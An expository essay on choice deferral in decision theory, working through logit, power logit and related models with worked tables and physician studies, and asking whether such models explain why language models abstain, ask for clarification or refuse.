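# Choice Deferral Under Decision Conflict, and Whether It Explains Why AI Systems Abstain or Refuse

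## Not choosing, and how choice models represent it

Choice deferral occurs when a person who could take one of the available options now puts off the decision or passes it to someone else. It interests psychologists and economists because people sometimes defer even when they would readily accept each option by itself. The economist Gerasimou (2020), in *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit*, mentions employees who go months without choosing a pension plan and patients who put off treatment, often harming their health, because they cannot decide which treatment to have. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also decline to choose at times, by replying that they do not know, asking what the user meant, or refusing a request.

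In a much-cited study of human deferral, *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed a questionnaire to family physicians in Ontario, and 287 replied. The questionnaire asked whether they would start a new medication for a patient with osteoarthritis and chronic hip pain. Half the doctors, picked at random, had one drug available. The other half had two similar drugs, ibuprofen and piroxicam according to The Incidental Economist's *JAMA Forum*. The share of doctors who started no drug was 28% when one was available and 47% when two were.

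Redelmeier and Shafir found similar discrepancies among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about carotid artery surgery, and among 41 Ontario legislators deciding about hospital closures (a small sample, since only 32% of the legislators answered). But they call such psychological factors "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions", in a passage reproduced in Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*.

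### Nothing good enough, or nothing clearly best

People may choose none of the options because none is good enough. Gerasimou quotes a textbook example in which the local cinema is showing three romantic comedies and the person would rather stay at home. A better film might change that person's mind, but adding a fourth romantic comedy would make no difference.

The doctors' behaviour does not fit this account. Most of those who saw one drug thought it good enough to prescribe, and adding a second drug to the list does not make the first less effective. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some doctors found it hard to decide between the two and so started neither. Decision conflict is this difficulty in comparing the alternatives, even when none of them is unacceptable. It should be worst when the best alternatives have almost the same value to the chooser. Removing an option may therefore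 help someone in conflict, but it cannot help someone who dislikes everything on offer.

An observer cannot tell the two reasons apart from a single decision, because the prescription goes unwritten either way. Telling them apart requires comparing a decision about the drug alone with a decision about the same drug beside another. In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) contrast classical decision theory, in which each alternative has a value and the chooser takes the highest, with the hypothesis that people more often delay or look for further alternatives when conflict is high. In several studies, they found that enlarging or improving the set of options could increase deferral, which would never happen if people simply maximized value.

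A menu is the set of alternatives offered in one decision, excluding the outside option, which is to take none of them. Deferral means taking the outside option by putting the choice off or handing it to someone else. A doctor who waits a month or sends the patient to a colleague is deferring. A language model also defers when it asks the user which of two files to delete, because it hands the choice back.

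Abstention and refusal are narrower, and both apply to AI systems. A system abstains when it declines to give an answer because it is unsure which answer is right or best. For example, it might say that it does not know an obscure chemist's birthday. A system refuses when it declines a request because it judges that fulfilling it would be harmful or against its rules, as with a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. It may have no doubt about what the instructions are. Because a system can use the same words in both cases, such as "I can't help with that," the cause should not be inferred from the wording.

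Gerasimou also distinguishes the outside option from a status quo. A tenant's current lease is a status quo because it has a rent and a location that the tenant can compare with those of other flats. The outside option has no attributes of its own. Real cases are often less clear. In the hip scenario, every option included referral to a surgeon, so a doctor who prescribed nothing was still doing something for the patient. "No new drug" is an outside option relative to the menu of drugs, but not to the patient's care as a whole.

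### The logit model, with and without an outside option

Choice models usually deal in probabilities, because the same person chooses differently on different occasions, and so do people who look alike to the researcher. In the logit model, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce's work of 1959, every alternative $a$ has a positive value $u(a)$, and the probability of choosing it from menu $A$ is its share of the total:

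$$\rho(a,A)=\frac{u(a)}{\sum_{b\in A}u(b)}$$

If two alternatives are worth 6 and 4, the chooser takes the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. These add up to 100%, so this version describes a forced choice or a person who never opts out.

The same formula can be derived from assumptions about what the researcher cannot observe. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) splits the utility of alternative $j$ into a part $V_j$, which the researcher knows up to some parameters, and a part $\varepsilon_j$, which the researcher treats as random. The chooser takes the alternative with the highest sum. If the random parts are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit, with $u(j)=e^{V_j}$. Models of this type are called random utility models, whatever the distribution of the random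 parts.

The usual way to let people opt out is to give the outside option, written $o$, a value of its own and add it to the total:

$$\rho(a,A)=\frac{v(a)}{v(o)+\sum_{b\in A}v(b)},\qquad \rho(o,A)=\frac{v(o)}{v(o)+\sum_{b\in A}v(b)}$$

The value $v(o)$ does not depend on the menu, and setting it to zero gives the forced-choice formula. Gerasimou interprets $v(o)$ as an acceptability threshold. Compared with opting out, the chooser is more likely to take an alternative worth more than $v(o)$ and less likely to take one worth less. This fixed-threshold model is a natural way to express the idea that people choose nothing when nothing is good enough.

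Suppose the outside option is worth 2. Adding it to the two alternatives above brings the total to 12, so the chooser opts out with probability 2/12, about 17%. Adding a third alternative worth 5 raises the total to 17.

| Option | Value | Two alternatives, forced choice | Two alternatives, may opt out | Three alternatives, may opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 35.3% |
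| Second | 4 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 23.5% |
| Third | 5 | – | – | 29.4% |
| None (outside option) | 2 | – | 16.7% | 11.8% |

The probability of opting out falls from 16.7% to 11.8%. It would fall with any positive values, because a new alternative adds to the denominator and leaves the numerator, $v(o)$, unchanged. This happens even though the new alternative's value, 5, lies between those of the other two and arguably makes the decision harder. The odds between any two options also stay the same. For example, the first alternative is three times as likely to be chosen as the outside option in both menus. If people opt out because of conflict, those odds should depend on what else is on the menu, which this model does not allow.

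### Regularity, and the doctors who violate it

The relevant property in the example is regularity, which means that adding an alternative never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, trace it to Block and Marschak's 1960 work and write it as $p(x,A)\ge p(x,B)$ whenever $x$ is in $A$ and $A$ is contained in $B$. The logit model satisfies regularity, as does every random utility model, because on any given occasion the chooser takes the outside option only if they prefer it to everything on the menu. A new alternative may therefore attract someone who would have opted out, but it cannot cause someone to opt out who would otherwise have picked something.

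The argument covers groups as well as individuals. Suppose every doctor in the Ontario survey had a private ranking of the drugs and of prescribing nothing, however much the rankings differed between doctors. Any doctor who prescribed nothing with two drugs available would also have prescribed nothing with only the first. Random assignment made the two halves of the sample alike, apart from chance, so the share prescribing nothing should have been no higher with two drugs than the 28% seen with one, but it was 47%. The fixed-threshold model predicts an even lower share. If the single drug is worth 72 and prescribing nothing is worth 28, to match the first group, adding a second drug of equal value lowers the predicted share to 28/172, about 16%.

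Another explanation is that the second drug changed the doctors' opinion of the first, perhaps by suggesting that no treatment for this patient was well established. The values themselves would then have changed with the menu, and regularity would fail even if the doctors had no difficulty comparing the drugs. The percentages alone cannot rule this out. Caliari and Petri count a violation of regularity as choice overload, the harm done by too many options, only if it also leaves the chooser worse off.

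Doctors may not reliably behave this way, either. Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, gave an osteoarthritis scenario to 192 physicians affiliated with Indiana University Medical Center and found no overall difference in how often they prescribed a drug (54.5% with one drug on offer and 56.0% with two). Deferral rose from 33% to 63% among physicians who did not supervise students, but a subgroup result is weak support when the whole sample shows no effect.

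A larger trial found the opposite. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave an updated version of the hip scenario to 402 American doctors. With one drug available, 57.5% chose to start it, and with two available, 67.8% chose one of them. Altinger and colleagues had picked drugs with similar risks and benefits so that none was obviously superior, which is close to the near tie where conflict should deter choice most. Their result is consistent with a fixed threshold, which predicts about 73% if the two drugs are equally attractive. The 1995 figures still clearly illustrate a violation of regularity, but they are poor evidence of how common such violations are among doctors, and researchers also dispute the wider evidence on people.

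### How a language model produces a response

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. The number $T$ is the temperature, which the developer or operator usually sets. At $T=1$ the formula is the ordinary logit with $e^{z}$ as the value, so two tokens with scores of 1.79 and 1.39 have values of about 6 and 4 and come up 60% and 40% of the time, if no other token has any appreciable chance. At a temperature of 0.5 the split is 69% to 31%, and at 2 it is 55% to 45%.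 As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of picking the top-scoring token approaches 100%. In economics "logit" is the name of the choice model, but in machine learning it means the raw score $z$, before softmax, so "score" is the safer word for $z$.

Softmax has no outside option. The token probabilities add up to one at any temperature, so a model always produces some token. "I don't know", "Which file do you mean?" and "I can't help with that" are ordinary strings of tokens, and how often a model produces them depends on its training and the preceding text. Two tokens can also be almost equally likely without two answers being close in probability. For example, "Paris" and "The" may be nearly tied as the first word of a reply about the capital of France, but both lead to the same answer.

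A language model need not obey regularity, even though its formula resembles the logit. Adding a third option to a question changes the text, which may change every score, including the scores of the words that begin an abstention. So we can't tell from the formula whether a model would behave like the fixed-threshold chooser in the table or like the doctors in the 1995 study.

Gerasimou models human deferral with the power logit, in which the value of the outside option depends on the menu and is relatively high when the alternatives are equally attractive. Does such an outside option explain why people defer? And does a deployed language model have anything like it, so that it abstains, asks the user or refuses more often when its candidate responses are nearly tied?

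## The power logit: an outside option whose value depends on the menu

The fixed-threshold model gives the outside option one value and keeps it there, whatever else is on the menu. The power logit computes that value from the alternatives instead. Each alternative $a$ has a positive number $\hat u(a)$, which Gerasimou calls its stimulus intensity, and the probability of choosing $a$ from menu $A$ is

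$$\rho(a,A)=\left(\frac{\hat u(a)}{\sum_{b\in A}\hat u(b)}\right)^{p},\qquad p>1$$

The fraction in brackets is the ordinary logit probability. Unless that probability is 1, raising it to a power above 1 makes it smaller. The probabilities of the alternatives then add up to less than 100%, and the outside option gets the rest.

Suppose two alternatives have stimulus intensities of 6 and 4. A chooser who had to pick one would take the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. With $p=2$, which Gerasimou calls the quadratic logit, the chooser takes the first 36% of the time, takes the second 16%, and defers the other 48%. The exponent measures how hesitant the chooser is. With $p=3$, the same percentages become 21.6%, 6.4% and 72%, and as $p$ approaches 1, deferral disappears.

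"Stimulus intensity" is close to utility, but calling it utility would mislead. In most of economics, a person is indifferent between two options with equal utility and would happily take either, whereas in the power logit, equality has to make the choice hard. Gerasimou points out that equal options are also the hard case in the drift diffusion model, a standard account of decision times in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it clearly favours one option. Gerasimou therefore regards the clash with economics as mostly semantic. That view is reasonable for two treatments with different side effects, but less convincing when the options are equal because they are practically the same thing, like two copies of one book.

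### Where the value comes from

To compare the power logit with the fixed-threshold model, it helps to write both in the same form. Let $w(a)=\hat u(a)^p$, and let

$$D(A)=\Big(\sum_{a\in A}\hat u(a)\Big)^{p}-\sum_{a\in A}\hat u(a)^{p}$$

The choice probabilities then become

$$\rho(a,A)=\frac{w(a)}{\sum_{b\in A}w(b)+D(A)},\qquad \rho(o,A)=\frac{D(A)}{\sum_{b\in A}w(b)+D(A)}$$

These are the fixed-threshold formulas with $D(A)$ in place of the constant $v(o)$, so $D(A)$ is the value of the outside option, on the same scale as the $w$'s. Gerasimou interprets it as the cost or complexity of the decision. $D(A)$ is zero for a menu with one alternative, because its two terms are then equal. It is positive for any larger menu, because the sum of positive numbers, raised to a power above 1, exceeds the sum of their separate powers.

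With $p=2$ we can see what $D$ consists of by expanding the square. For intensities $x$ and $y$, $(x+y)^2=x^2+y^2+2xy$. The first two terms are the $w$'s, which leaves $D=2xy$. A third alternative with intensity $z$ adds two more products, so $D=2(xy+xz+yz)$. In general,

$$D(A)=2\sum_{\text{pairs }\{a,b\}}\hat u(a)\,\hat u(b)$$

The difficulty of a menu is therefore the sum of the difficulties of its pairs, as if the chooser had to compare every alternative with every other. For intensities of 6 and 4, $D$ is 48 and the $w$'s are 36 and 16. Adding an alternative with an intensity of 5 raises $D$ to 148 and the sum of the $w$'s to 77, so deferral rises from 48% to about 66%. This breakdown into pairs is special to $p=2$. With $p=3$, for example, $D$ also contains the term $6xyz$, which involves three alternatives.

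### Two rounds that must agree

*The Decision-Conflict Logit* (Gerasimou, 2023), a set of conference slides, interprets the square as the result of sampling twice. A hesitant chooser draws two independent, noisy samples of information about the menu and takes an alternative only if it comes out on top both times.

For example, a patient might compare surgery with medication on Monday and again on Thursday, each time leaning towards surgery with probability 60% and medication with probability 40%. The patient favours surgery both times with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and medication both times with probability 16%. In the remaining 48% of cases the two comparisons disagree, and the patient puts off the decision. $D$ counts these disagreements, and it includes a factor of 2 because the two options can be favoured in either order. With $p=3$ there would be three comparisons, and all three would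 have to agree. The formula also works for $p=1.5$, but that can't be a number of comparisons, so in such cases it is safer to treat $p$ as just a measure of hesitation.

Nobody in this story has to notice that the options are close. The patient never judges that surgery and medication are nearly tied, and defers simply because two attempts at the same comparison gave different answers, which happens more often when the options are close. (One could run the same procedure on a language model by drawing two answers.)

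Gerasimou derives the formula from the same model of noisy values as the standard logit. In round $l$ the person perceives alternative $i$ as worth $v_i+\varepsilon_i^l$, a fixed part plus noise from the extreme value distribution. The probability that $i$ has the highest perceived value in one round is the usual logit expression with $\hat u(i)=e^{v_i}$. If the noise is independent across the two rounds, the probability that $i$ comes first in both is the square of that expression.

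Gerasimou admits that independence is a demanding assumption. On Thursday the patient probably remembers Monday's conclusion and some of the reasons for it. If the same errors came back in full, the two rounds would always agree and the patient would never defer, so partial memory should bring deferral below what the formula gives. Group data also call for caution. If 60 patients in a hundred always prefer surgery and 40 always prefer medication, the group splits 60 to 40, but none of its members is in conflict. To use the formula on a group, one has to either assume that its members are alike apart from momentary noise or know enough about each person to estimate individual intensities.

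### When deferral rises and when it falls

It is tempting to summarize the model by saying that the outside option gains value as the alternatives get closer. This is true of $D$ if the total intensity stays the same. For two alternatives and $p=2$,

$$D=2xy=\tfrac12\left[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right]$$

and with $x+y$ fixed, $D$ is largest when $x=y$ and falls as the gap widens. But if the total changes, $D$ can grow while the alternatives move apart and deferral falls.

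| Intensities | Compared with (10, 10) | Sum of the $w$'s | $D$ | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | – | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 12, 8 | same total, small gap | 208 | 192 | 48% |
| 15, 5 | same total, large gap | 250 | 150 | 37.5% |
| 20, 10 | one doubled | 500 | 400 | 44% |
| 15, 10 | one improved by 5 | 325 | 300 | 48% |
| 5, 10 | one worsened by 5 | 125 | 100 | 44% |
| 100, 100 | both ten times higher | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% |

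Doubling the first of two equal alternatives doubles $D$, from 200 to 400, but the sum of the $w$'s grows faster, from 200 to 500. Deferral depends on the ratio of $D$ to that sum. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.8, so deferral drops from 50% to 44%.

The second and third rows of the table show what psychologists call the relative-desirability effect, in which people defer less as the gap between two options widens, other things equal. Gerasimou proves that the power logit produces this effect for every $p$ above 1, whether the total of $\hat u$ or the total of $w$ is held constant. For example, intensities of 14 and 2 have the same $w$ total as 10 and 10 (200), but $D$ is only 56 and deferral is 22%.

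The rows for (15, 10) and (5, 10) show a stranger prediction. If two alternatives both start at 10, worsening one by 5 reduces deferral more than improving it by 5. This is because deferral depends only on the ratio of the two intensities, which is 2 to 1 after the worsening but only 3 to 2 after the improvement. An improvement would have to double the alternative's intensity to reduce deferral as much. Gerasimou presents this as a novel prediction that matters to sellers and consumers. For example, a shop whose customers can't decide between two equally attractive phones might sell more phones by making one of them slightly less attractive.

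I would not put much weight on this asymmetry, since it depends on the units, but the mathematics is clear enough.

Suppose that $\hat u=e^{v}$, as in the derivation from two noisy rounds. Lowering $v$ by one point divides the intensity by $e$, and raising it by one point multiplies the intensity by $e$. Both changes produce the same ratio between the two alternatives' intensities, so they reduce deferral equally. Gerasimou uses this exponential form when fitting the model to people's film ratings, so lowering a rating by one point has the same effect as raising it by one point. Whether the shop should make a phone worse or better therefore depends on how price and quality translate into $\hat u$, which the model doesn't specify.

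Gerasimou finds that when firms compete in price and quality for hesitant consumers of this kind, the outside option acts as an extra competitor and pushes the firms to offer better quality.

### Adding options

If all $n$ alternatives on a menu have the same intensity, each has a logit share of $1/n$, and the chooser takes each with probability $n^{-p}$. Together they account for $n\cdot n^{-p}=n^{1-p}$, which leaves

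$$\rho(o,A)=1-n^{1-p}$$

for deferral. Gerasimou proves that this is a ceiling: no menu of $n$ alternatives produces more deferral, and only equal alternatives produce as much.

| Equal alternatives | $p=1.5$ | $p=2$ | $p=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 42.3% | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 68.4% | 90% | 99% |

The figures for ten alternatives look far too high for most shops and restaurants. Gerasimou recommends the model for menus small enough that people consider everything on them.

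Below the ceiling, a new alternative can push deferral either way. Gerasimou's main example uses $p=2$ and adds alternatives one at a time to a menu that starts with a good one, $a$, and a very poor one, $b$:

| Option | Intensity | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ | $\{a,b,c,d\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 98.03% | 25.00% | 0.69% |
| $b$ | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| $c$ | 9.9 | – | 24.50% | 0.68% |
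| $d$ | 100 | – | – | 69.44% |
| Outside option | – | 1.96% | 50.50% | 29.18% |

With only $a$ and $b$ on the menu, deferral is just under 2%, because $a$ is much better than $b$. Adding $c$, which is almost as good as $a$, raises deferral to 50.5%. Then adding $d$, which is ten times as intense as $a$, lowers it to 29.2%. Gerasimou calls this pattern roller-coaster choice overload, since a longer menu increases deferral only when no option is clearly best.

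In this example, the value of the outside option rises at every step, from 2 to 202 to 4,202, while the sum of the $w$'s goes from 100 to 198 to 10,198. When an alternative is added to a menu that already has at least two, deferral falls if the sum of the $w$'s grows by a larger percentage than $D$, and rises if it grows by a smaller one. With fewer than two alternatives, $D$ is zero and has no percentage increase. Adding $c$ roughly doubles the sum of the $w$'s but multiplies $D$ by about 100, so deferral rises. Adding $d$ multiplies the sum by about 51 and $D$ by about 21, so deferral falls. In the fixed-threshold model, the outside option's value never increases, and every addition reduces deferral.

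The power logit therefore violates regularity, but only for the outside option. Each new alternative increases both the $w$'s and $D$ in the denominator, so the probability of choosing any existing alternative can only fall. With real people, adding an alternative can make an existing one more popular. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which 36% of one group chose a nice pen over six dollars. When a second group could also choose a less attractive pen, 46% took the nice one. The power logit cannot reproduce such an increase for any values of $\hat u$ and $p$.

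### The three axioms

Gerasimou shows that the power logit is equivalent to three axioms together. Each axiom is a condition on choice probabilities that an observer could in principle check without knowing any of the intensities.

The first, positivity, requires the chooser to take every alternative on a menu with probability above zero. The second, a weaker form of Luce's choice axiom, requires the odds between any two alternatives to stay the same whatever else is on the menu, but lets the odds between an alternative and the outside option change. In the roller-coaster example, adding $d$ leaves the odds of $a$ against $c$ unchanged, at slightly better than even. Adding $c$ changes the odds of $a$ against deferring from 50:1 to about 1:2.

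The third axiom, root additivity, does most of the work. It requires a single $p$ above 1 such that, in every menu,

$$\sum_{a\in A}\rho(a,A)^{1/p}=1$$

With $p=2$, taking the square roots of the choice probabilities, 36% and 16%, recovers the forced-choice shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to one. For two alternatives and $p=2$, the axiom reduces to a condition in Gerasimou's slides that the probability of deferral equals twice the square root of the product of the two choice probabilities. Here this is 2 × √(0.36 × 0.16), or 48%.

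The first two axioms imply that the choice probabilities in a menu are proportional to fixed positive numbers $w(a)$, so $\rho(a,A)=k(A)\,w(a)$ for some factor $k(A)$ that depends on the menu. Substituting this into root additivity gives $k(A)^{1/p}\sum w(a)^{1/p}=1$. Solving for $k(A)$ and writing $\hat u(a)$ for $w(a)^{1/p}$ gives the power logit.

Testing root additivity requires more than one menu. For any menu with at least two alternatives and some deferral, exactly one $p$ makes the roots add up to one, because their sum increases steadily with $p$. The test is whether the same $p$ also works for other menus. For example, a fixed-threshold chooser facing alternatives worth 6 and 4 and an outside option worth 2 opts out 16.7% of the time. A power logit with $p\approx1.27$ matches all three of that chooser's probabilities. But if a third alternative worth 5 is added, the fixed-threshold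 model predicts that opting out will fall to 11.8%, while the power logit predicts that it will rise to 25.4%.

Root additivity also implies that a person always takes a lone alternative, because the sum then has only one term, which must equal one. Gerasimou defends this with the example of a patient who has a life-threatening disease. If only one treatment can cure it, the patient has nothing to gain by waiting and accepts it immediately. If there are two, one more effective and the other with milder side effects, the patient may well take time to think, even though either would have been acceptable alone.

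Gerasimou concedes that people sometimes turn down a lone option, but keeps the assumption that they never do because it isolates decision difficulty from other reasons for deferring, such as disliking everything on the menu. As a result, the model cannot fit even the study that best illustrates it. In Redelmeier and Shafir's survey of Ontario doctors, 28% prescribed nothing when only one drug was available, whereas the power logit predicts zero. One could add to the model a group of doctors, 28% of the total, who would prescribe nothing in any case. The rise to 47% with two drugs would then mean that about 26% of the others deferred because of conflict, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 1.44 if the two drugs were equally attractive.

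Under the same assumption, deferral is zero with one alternative, so adding a second must always increase it. In the trial by Altinger and colleagues, adding a second drug reduced the share of doctors who started neither, from 42.5% to 32.2%. The model can't produce that drop with any choice of $\hat u$ and $p$. A defender of the model would have to say that many of those doctors found the first drug unsuitable and the second one acceptable, in which case their reasons for not prescribing were outside the model's scope.

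### Ratios and spread

Multiplying every intensity on a menu by the same number doesn't change the model's predictions, because the number cancels out of the fractions. So (10, 10) and (100, 100) both give 50% deferral, and two equally attractive poor treatments lead to as much deferral as two excellent ones. Gerasimou intends the model for menus on which everything is good enough to choose, which excludes truly poor treatments. Even on those menus, the model predicts the same deferral for two equally attractive options whether they are barely acceptable or superb.

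Gerasimou's slides cite three studies for an "absolute attractiveness" effect, in which people defer less when both options are better, and reproduce it with another formula for $D$. In the power logit, improving both options by the same amount increases deferral instead. With $p=2$, deferral rises from 44% at intensities of 5 and 10 to almost 50% at intensities of 50 and 55, because a gap of 5 is proportionally smaller at the higher level.

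A less obvious limit is that the gap between the best two alternatives can be a poor guide to deferral when the menu has more than two. With two alternatives, deferral depends on how close they are, but with more it depends on how the intensity is spread over the whole menu. If an alternative's share is its logit probability, then with $p=2$ deferral is one minus the sum of the squared shares. That sum is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration.

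Suppose one menu has two alternatives with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and another has a favourite with a share of 0.6 and eight others with 0.05 each. The favourite is one and a half times as intense as the runner-up in the first menu and twelve times as intense in the second, so only the first is close to a tie. Yet deferral is higher in the second. With $p=2$, it is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16, or 48%, in the first menu and 1 − 0.36 − 8 × 0.0025, or 62%, in the second. The order is the same with $p=1.2$ (13% and 24%) and with $p=3$ (72% and 78%).

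The two-round interpretation explains why. In each round, there is a 40% chance that something other than the favourite wins. If the favourite loses both rounds and there is only one other alternative, that alternative wins both and the person chooses it, but if there are eight, the two rounds will probably have different winners and the person defers. This may be a fair description of someone distracted by many minor possibilities, but it does not fit someone who sees at a glance that one option is far ahead. Evidence that people or machines defer more when their choices are widely spread would therefore support the power logit without showing that near ties at the top cause deferral.

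### The red bus and the blue bus

The oldest objection to Luce's model concerns nearly identical options, and it also applies to the power logit. Kruis and colleagues quote the original example, which the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960. A person choosing between a recording of Debussy's quartet and a recording of Beethoven's eighth symphony takes the Debussy with probability 3/5. The person likes a second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, exactly as much as the first. If all three are available, Luce's axiom keeps the odds between Debussy and each Beethoven at 3 to 2, so the probability of choosing Debussy must fall to 3/7. The person prefers Debussy but now chooses Beethoven more often, merely because there are two recordings of it. We would expect Debussy to stay at 3/5 and the two Beethovens to share the rest, and Kruis and colleagues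 report that comparable experiments have since confirmed this.

The better-known version, which Indiana University's *Random Utility Models 2* credits to the economist Daniel McFadden, is about commuting. A commuter is equally likely to take the car or a red bus. The bus company then introduces a blue bus that is otherwise the same. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* shows that the ordinary logit reduces the car's probability from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing relevant to a driver has changed. The nested logit avoids this by grouping the buses, so that the commuter in effect chooses first between car and bus and then between the two buses. The car keeps its probability of 1/2, and each bus gets 1/4.

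Gerasimou concedes that the power logit has the same problem, which follows from the second axiom. Among commuters who do choose, the car's share again falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The outside option adds another problem, because the duplicate bus also increases deferral. With $p=2$ and equal intensities, a commuter facing a car and a red bus defers 50% of the time, and adding a blue bus raises this to 67%. It is hard to believe that a bus that differs only in color would lead an additional one in six commuters to defer. If the car breaks down and only the two buses are left, the commuter still defers half the time, though the sensible choice is to board whichever comes first.

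One remedy is to merge duplicates before computing $D$, but someone has to decide what counts as a duplicate. Duplicates cause the same problem in AI systems that pick from a list of options by softmax. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) calls this failure "option splitting" and proposes discounting options whose internal representations are similar, so that no one has to group them in advance.

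Similarity can also make a comparison easier, which is a problem for the idea that close options are hard to choose between. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site gives each model a single score, which can be used to calculate how often it should beat any other model. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B, a smaller version of the same model, in 64.7% of their decisive votes, when their results against other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues favour an explanation that goes back to Debreu, which is that two near-copies differ in only a few details, so it is easy to see which has the better ones.

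Voters also declared ties more often between versions of the same model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). A tie is the closest the site comes to letting people choose neither, although a voter who declares one has reached a judgment and so has not deferred. Bakshi and colleagues then asked language models to judge menus of three answers, and found that a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as in the bus example. This shift was clear when they pooled the choices over all prompts, but within a single prompt it was smaller and clear for only two of the four judges.

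In the power logit, alternatives differ only in $\hat u$. A choice between two versions of one chatbot must therefore produce as much deferral as a choice between two unrelated chatbots whenever the intensities in each pair are in the same ratio, even if one comparison is much easier.

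## Other formulas for not choosing, and which fit people's answers

The 30 June 2021 version of Gerasimou's paper contains two formulas for deferral that the latest version omits. In the reciprocal-differences model, people defer less when both options are better, a pattern the power logit cannot reproduce. In the dual logit, options can be good in different ways, so a hard trade-off can cause more deferral than a plain tie. Other explanations of deferral do not depend on how close the options are, and one survey compared several of them on the same people's answers.

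### Dividing by the gap

The reciprocal-differences model, like the power logit, gives the outside option a value $D$ that depends on the menu. For two alternatives,

$$D(\{a,b\})=\frac{\lambda}{|u(a)-u(b)|}$$

where $u$ is utility and $\lambda$ is a positive number that measures how sensitive the person is to conflict. Halving the gap between the utilities doubles $D$. The person defers with probability $D/(u(a)+u(b)+D)$, which simplifies to

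$$\rho(o,\{a,b\})=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+|u(a)^2-u(b)^2|}$$

because the sum of two numbers times their difference equals the difference of their squares. With $\lambda=8$, the model gives these results:

| Utilities | Compared with (10, 8) | $D$ | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8 | – | 4 | 18% |
| 9.1, 8.9 | same total, smaller gap | 40 | 69% |
| 20, 18 | same gap, both better | 4 | 10% |
| 10, 9 | weaker option improved | 8 | 30% |

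Raising both utilities by 10 leaves $D$ at 4, but $D$ is now smaller relative to the value of the alternatives, so deferral falls from 18% to 10%.

At an exact tie, the formula divides by zero. As the gap closes, deferral approaches 100%, however good the options are and however small $\lambda$ is. For example, utilities of 1,000 and 1,000.00001 give 99.8% deferral. Gerasimou avoids the division by zero with an axiom that no two alternatives on a menu are equally likely to be chosen, but this excludes exact ties, where conflict should be worst.

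The formula comes from the drift diffusion model of decision times. In that model, the average time to choose between two options is the same fraction, $\lambda$ over the gap, multiplied by a second factor that shrinks to zero as the gap closes. The product stays finite, so even a perfectly balanced decision ends eventually. The reciprocal-differences model has trouble at a tie because it drops the second factor and keeps only the fraction, which grows without limit as the gap closes.

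For larger menus, Gerasimou suggests adding up the $D$'s of all the pairs. Adding an alternative worth 9 to the menu (10, 8) then raises predicted deferral from 18% to 43%, while adding one worth 20 instead lowers it to 13%. The power logit produces the same roller-coaster pattern. But summing over pairs also lets a near tie between two bad options cause deferral when a third is clearly best. If someone has a job offer worth 100 and two others worth 1 and 1.01, the model predicts that they will turn down all three 89% of the time. Gerasimou defends the sum by suggesting that an inefficient searcher may find every comparison relevant, but that is hard to believe when one offer is so much better than the others.

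### Two criteria that must agree

In the dual logit, a person judges the options by two criteria and takes an alternative only if both favour it. If $s_1(a)$ and $s_2(a)$ are the alternative's logit shares when the person goes by the first criterion alone and by the second alone, the probability of choosing it is their product:

$$\rho(a,A)=s_1(a)\,s_2(a)$$

If the two criteria are the same, this is the power logit with $p=2$. Suppose that a patient compares treatments A and B by how well they work and by how mild their side effects are:

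| Case | Effectiveness (A, B) | Mildness (A, B) | Takes A | Takes B | Defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 16% | 16% | 68% |
| Plain tie | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A better on both | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Tie on one criterion | 8, 2 | 5, 5 | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The patient defers more often over the trade-off than over the plain tie, although neither case has an overall favourite. This matches the ordinary idea of a dilemma better than the power logit does, since with $p=2$ the power logit never gives more than 50% deferral for two options. Raising A's effectiveness from 8 to 18 sharpens the trade-off and increases deferral to 74%, while making A as mild as B lowers deferral to 50%. A drug company with a strong but harsh treatment would therefore do better to reduce its side effects than to make it stronger.

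The prediction in the last row of the table is harder to accept. Whenever two options tie on one criterion, the model predicts 50% deferral, no matter how far apart they are on the other. In effect, the model picks a winner on the tied criterion at random, and the person defers if that option loses on the other criterion, which happens half the time. So a customer choosing between two phones at the same price would leave without one half the time, even if one phone were far better. Gerasimou's explanation is that equality in one dimension already makes the two goods very similar.

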